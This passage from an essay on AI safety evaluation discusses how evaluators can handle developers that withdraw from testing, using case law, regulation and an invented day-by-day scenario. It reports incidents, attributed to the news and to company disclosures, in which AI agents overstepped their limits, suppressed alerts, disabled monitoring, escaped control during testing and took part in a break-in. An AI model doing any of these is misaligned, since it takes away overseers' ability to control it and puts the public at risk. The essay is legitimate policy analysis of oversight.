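These limits matter little if the developer can keep asking for another 60 days. After four periods, or 240 days, it may have replaced the model, and a finding about a model no longer on sale might cost it only $5 million. Leaving would cost $40 million, so even a developer certain to fail would stay, but customers would learn about faults too late to avoid them. Members that had passed would suffer too, because customers couldn't tell them apart from members still making repairs.

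Some faults take longer than 60 days to repair. In those cases, the evaluator can publish on day 60 that the repair is unfinished, then update the report when the model passes.

### Private notice before publication

Every cure period begins with a private warning, which could prompt the developer to leave. Farhi and colleagues quote the law professor John Coffee, who told a US Senate committee in 2008 that credit-rating agencies charged clients for advice that included their likely rating. A client that disliked the likely rating could then decide not to seek one.

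An AI evaluator should therefore give private notice only once the developer can no longer prevent publication. The public still has to wait, which could be dangerous if criminals are already exploiting the fault. The evaluator should be able to shorten the notice period in an emergency and immediately warn anyone directly at risk, such as a hospital that uses the model.

### When the evaluator publishes nothing

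The US government removed the risk of an embarrassing report when it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Hindustan Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the order in June 2026, and that CAISI was still testing models internally. CAISI had not resumed publication by November, according to ABC News.

If findings are kept secret from the public, a developer has to worry mainly about how officials will react. Suppose a publicly known failure would cost a developer $60 million in lost customers and $40 million through government action. With secrecy, a developer that is certain to fail loses $40 million by staying instead of $100 million, so it has much less reason to leave.

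But customers can't use an unpublished finding to choose a safer model, and outside researchers can't check whether the test was any good. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. It also reports that critics worry the centre's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. Without published reports, outsiders would struggle to tell if this had happened. In August, Congress began asking why publication had stopped.

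No public evidence suggests that officials silenced CAISI to keep developers in testing. The order came during a dispute within the administration over who should assess models. At about the same time, OpenAI was publicly calling for CAISI to get more resources and responsibilities, so it evidently did not see the centre's public reports as a reason to abandon it. If officials were worried about revealing methods of attack, CAISI could still have published a grade for each model without describing those methods.

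### Safety evidence in California's lawsuit

A bad finding can also cost a developer money in court. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its testing, and that this violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

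Much of the reported evidence came from OpenAI itself. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cited two of OpenAI's publications. In one, OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In the other, it found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

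Outside evaluators seem to have played a small part in the case so far. News reports on the lawsuit don't attribute any of the state's allegations to an evaluator's findings. The state alleges in its complaint that about 700 agents took part in the attack. METR's August investigation gives the same figure, but the state could also have taken it from the report OpenAI published at the same time. OpenAI cites independent reports in its defence, as part of what it calls an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem.

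A dated warning from an evaluator could help a plaintiff show that a developer knew about a danger and did nothing. When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, the state's attorney general said the company had ignored "internal and external safety warnings", according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A dated warning could also help a developer that fixed the problem promptly.

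The financial risk is hard to estimate. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. But the state is also asking the court to order changes to how OpenAI works and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

Disclosing less is also risky for a developer, although a developer might draw that lesson from the case. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office said the full scope of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had failed to answer detailed questions. OpenAI, which was under political pressure, still announced its agreements with four outside evaluators the week of the lawsuit.

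OpenAI also complained that California had singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, model a similar risk for companies that voluntarily reduce pollution. These companies' efforts may help prevent new legislation, but if a law passes anyway, regulators may demand more from the companies that have shown they can do better. A developer that fears this might limit its cooperation with evaluators even if it expects good results.

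### Legal protection for candid testing

A law could encourage developers to accept thorough tests by limiting how plaintiffs can use the results. A similar rule in American federal courts generally stops plaintiffs from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence, partly because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs.

Broad protection for AI testing would help developers hide misconduct. A developer could give an evaluator its most damaging evidence, release the model anyway, and tell a court that the evidence was confidential. Developers with the most to hide would also benefit most from the protection, and Lenox suspected that this kind of benefit had drawn heavy polluters into Responsible Care.

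Narrower protection would cover the evaluator's report but not the underlying facts. A plaintiff couldn't use the report to prove negligence, but could still obtain the developer's own records and question its employees. The developer would lose the protection if it released the model without fixing a serious fault, missed the cure deadline, or misled the public about the result. Developers would then be less afraid of finding faults, but they would still be liable if they ignored them.

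Even narrow protection would make some cases harder for injured people to win. Without the report, they might not know which records to request, and they might be unable to pay an expert to repeat the test. A court could help by letting their lawyers read the report in confidence and use it to find other evidence. Regulators should also be able to read the full report and order repairs, even if they couldn't use it to seek a fine.

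## Responding when a developer leaves or threatens to

A developer can end its cooperation in an afternoon, so an evaluator should decide in advance who will respond and what they may offer. Otherwise the job will probably fall to the testers, who have the most work to lose.

### Answering a threat

The evaluator should first write down who made the threat, in what words, and which results the developer had already seen. It should then send the note to the developer for correction, so that an executive who was only complaining about the schedule can say so and one who was hinting at leaving knows there is a record. The evaluator should also log every later change to its draft, with the reason, because fear of losing access can lead it to soften a report even without a threat.

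Someone outside the testing team, such as a board member or lawyer at a small evaluator, should reply to the developer. That person may not know enough about the test to recognise a valid complaint, so they should pass technical objections to the testers in writing, without mentioning that the developer has left or might leave. If Larkfield, the invented developer, complains that a task was unrealistic and adds that it is reconsidering its membership, the testers should see only the complaint about the task.

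Whoever negotiates with the developer should have no power to change the finding. Before replying, the evaluator can save a dated copy of its draft and test plan. It can then change the draft only in response to evidence. When CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it similarly committed to its benchmarks in advance so that it could not choose them to suit the results.

The negotiator should offer only what the rules already allow every member, such as a repeat of a disputed test or an extra week to comment. If Larkfield proposes a real improvement, the evaluator can adopt it for all members from the next round of tests.

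### The first steps after an exit

Once a developer leaves, the evaluator should copy the records it is entitled to keep into storage the developer can't reach. If the developer has forgotten to close an account, the evaluator shouldn't use it. Using it might be illegal, and would give the developer a good reason for having left.

How an evaluator should report an unfinished test depends on the order in which it ran the tasks. Suppose Larkfield leaves after its model has attempted 60 of 150 tasks and failed 12. If the evaluator ran the tasks in random order, 20% is a fair estimate of the model's failure rate on all 150. If it began with the hardest tasks, the true rate could be as low as 8%, because the model might have passed the other 90. Evaluators should therefore randomise the order of tasks whenever they can.

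The evaluator should then announce what it tested and what it did not, without guessing at the developer's motive. The British government did this poorly in September 2026, when reporters asked why AISI had not tested Claude Mythos 5.1. In the statement ITPro quotes, a Cabinet Office spokesperson praised AISI's collaboration with Anthropic and said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but did not mention Mythos 5.1. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* does better by listing the models Apollo has assessed. The entry for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment. It gives no reason, so readers can't tell whether Apollo lacked time, access or confidence in its results.

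The developer should have space to reply. When AISI published its second report on the July 2026 testing incident, Anthropic published its own account the same day, so readers could compare the two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. It also notes that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was AISI's standard practice then but no longer is. The two organisations were still working together, though, and a developer that has just walked out may be less helpful.

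If the results suggest a serious danger, the evaluator should also tell officials who have the power to act. These are the EU's AI Office for a model on sale in Europe, and the attorney general in California. The evaluator's lawyers must first check what its confidentiality terms allow. Even if the evaluator can't share the results, it may be able to report that a test took place and when it stopped, so that officials would at least know what to ask the developer. An external auditor hired under the White House Accord is a poor substitute for these officials, because the developer chooses the auditor.

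### Testing a model on public sale

An evaluator can still test a model after release, most easily if the model is open-weight. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in the same month that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released it. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded another Chinese model and ran it on its own cloud servers. The centre reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to check that it had set the model up correctly. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved building attacks on flawed software.

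Such tests can also correct a developer's claims. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months before it. On CAISI's tests, which included unpublished tasks, it performed more like a model released eight months before it.

These tests come too late to influence a release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and NIST did not publish the assessment until 17 July. (Officials had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, so the order evidently had exceptions.) CAISI also warned that Z.ai's own online service, which it did not test, might give different results, especially on safeguards.

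Closed models are harder to test without permission. CAISI compared GLM-5.2's abilities with those of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but it used versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public can't get. An evaluator that Larkfield had shut out would have to use the public version, whose refusals can hide what the model can do.

Testing a public model also reveals nothing about earlier versions, internal warnings or models that a developer uses only in-house. Even when OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated in 2025 to run their safety tests on each other's models, they tested only public ones. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes this as a potential shortcoming.

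The developer's terms of service may forbid the test. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), these terms often prohibit independent safety research, so researchers risk losing their accounts or legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends protecting responsible testers from lawsuits and account suspensions, and notes that developers can promise this by contract without waiting for a law. An evaluator could ask for the promise when a developer joins and make it binding even after the developer leaves.

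An evaluator with that permission could announce that it will test the public models of every developer that leaves. Leaving would then delay an unfavourable finding by only a few weeks, if the fault shows up in the public version.

### Keeping the other members

The evaluator should call each remaining member separately on the day it announces the exit, before they read about it in the press. A group call about how to treat a departed rival could cause trouble under competition law. The evaluator should give every member the same facts and the same terms. If the departing developer had a valid complaint, such as poor data security, the evaluator should fix the problem for everyone.

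Developers that stay in testing may feel penalised for their honesty. OpenAI, for example, had to accept AISI's unflattering results about Astra, while AISI had nothing to publish about Mythos 5.1. An evaluator can reduce this unfairness by listing untested models next to the results for tested ones.

A developer that wants to return should first submit the model it withheld. Britain does not seem to have set this condition after the October reversal that The Straits Times reported, and no public evidence shows whether AISI later tested the models it had missed.

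AISI had good reason not to treat OpenAI and Anthropic as though they had left by choice, because the US had asked them to withhold models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. AISI could still have asked for the missing models without penalising anyone, and testing them late would have given it a baseline for the next models.

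### Agreeing in advance what a dangerous result means

Developers could also agree beforehand how they will all respond if a model proves dangerous. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out an early plan of this kind in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). As Felstead describes it, evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models. Other developers then learn of the failure and pause similar work. Everyone investigates the danger and takes precautions, and work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds.

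This would change a developer's reasons for leaving. Suppose a pause would cost Larkfield $100 million, including $60 million in business lost to rivals that carried on. If the rivals pause too, Larkfield loses only $40 million, so it has less reason to avoid the test. But the rivals would then lose money because Larkfield failed, and a rival that hears Larkfield's model is doing badly might leave to escape the pause.

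Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the plan, which carry different risks under American competition law.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the developers | Considerable, because competitors agree to restrict supply |
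| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, which tells every developer when a model fails | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still real |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None from obeying it |

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses an essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. A pause would also need a rule for developers that leave testing, because a developer that skips the test can't trigger the pause. Felstead explains that such an agreement is legally difficult because the commitments and checks that would make a pause work are also evidence of an agreement among competitors.

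Four subscribers to AI services made a similar argument in court that September, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay. The subscribers did not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover agreements to slow down, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

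American officials doubt that developers need an exemption from antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any leading developer with a concern. Companies can also ask the department to review a specific plan in advance. A 2014 policy statement treats sharing technical information about cyber threats as unlikely to break antitrust law, but it doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or release dates. Agreeing to warn each other about a dangerous capability would therefore probably carry less legal risk for developers than agreeing to stop work.

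A mutual auditor may soon be available. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If the body could order pauses, its members would be exposed to lawsuits like the one in September because it would have no government mandate.

### An invented case, day by day

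Larkfield is one of five developers that submit models to a small evaluator. Their agreement lets the evaluator keep its records, publish its findings and test public models after a developer leaves, but it doesn't require developers to give notice before leaving. The evaluator has just told Larkfield that its new model failed 12 of the first 60 tasks.

| Day | What happens | What the evaluator decides | Sign that it is going wrong |
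|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A Larkfield executive mentions "reconsidering" outside testing | It records the remark, saves the draft and asks a board member to reply | The lead tester phones Larkfield to smooth things over |
| 3 | Larkfield calls some tasks unrealistic and wants a milder summary | It rechecks all 12 failures but won't negotiate the summary | The summary changes before the recheck ends |
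| 7 | The recheck shows that two failures were invalid | It corrects the count to 10 of 60 | It drops a valid failure too, as a gesture |
| 8 | Larkfield ends access | It secures its records and stops testing | Somebody tries an old login |
| 9 | A journalist calls | It publishes the dates and scope of the test, phones the other members and alerts the AI Office | A member hears the news from the journalist |
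| 12 | Another member asks for a milder summary of its own report | It offers the same recheck that Larkfield had | The board discusses an exception "just this once" |
| 14 | The draft report is ready | It gives Larkfield ten working days to reply | It agrees to wait for as long as Larkfield needs |
| 21 | Larkfield releases the model | It repeats the 60 tasks on the public version | It asks Larkfield for permission it already has |
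| 28 | Larkfield replies that it has fixed the model | It prints the reply next to the finding | It replaces the finding with the reply |
| 30 | The public version has failed 2 of the 60 tasks | It publishes both results | It announces that the model is now safe |

The decision on day 9 carries the most risk for Larkfield, because some customers will assume the worst from the announcement alone. But if the evaluator waited until day 30, customers might buy the model on day 21 without knowing that its test had stopped early. The evaluator can limit the unfairness to Larkfield by stating that the test was incomplete and that the company will have a chance to respond.

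The results on day 30 have several possible explanations. Larkfield may have repaired the model or added safeguards that hide the fault, or the model may have recognised tasks it had seen before. The evaluator can't tell which is correct from the public version, so it should invite Larkfield to rejoin by submitting both the version it withdrew and the one it released, with the safeguards switched off.
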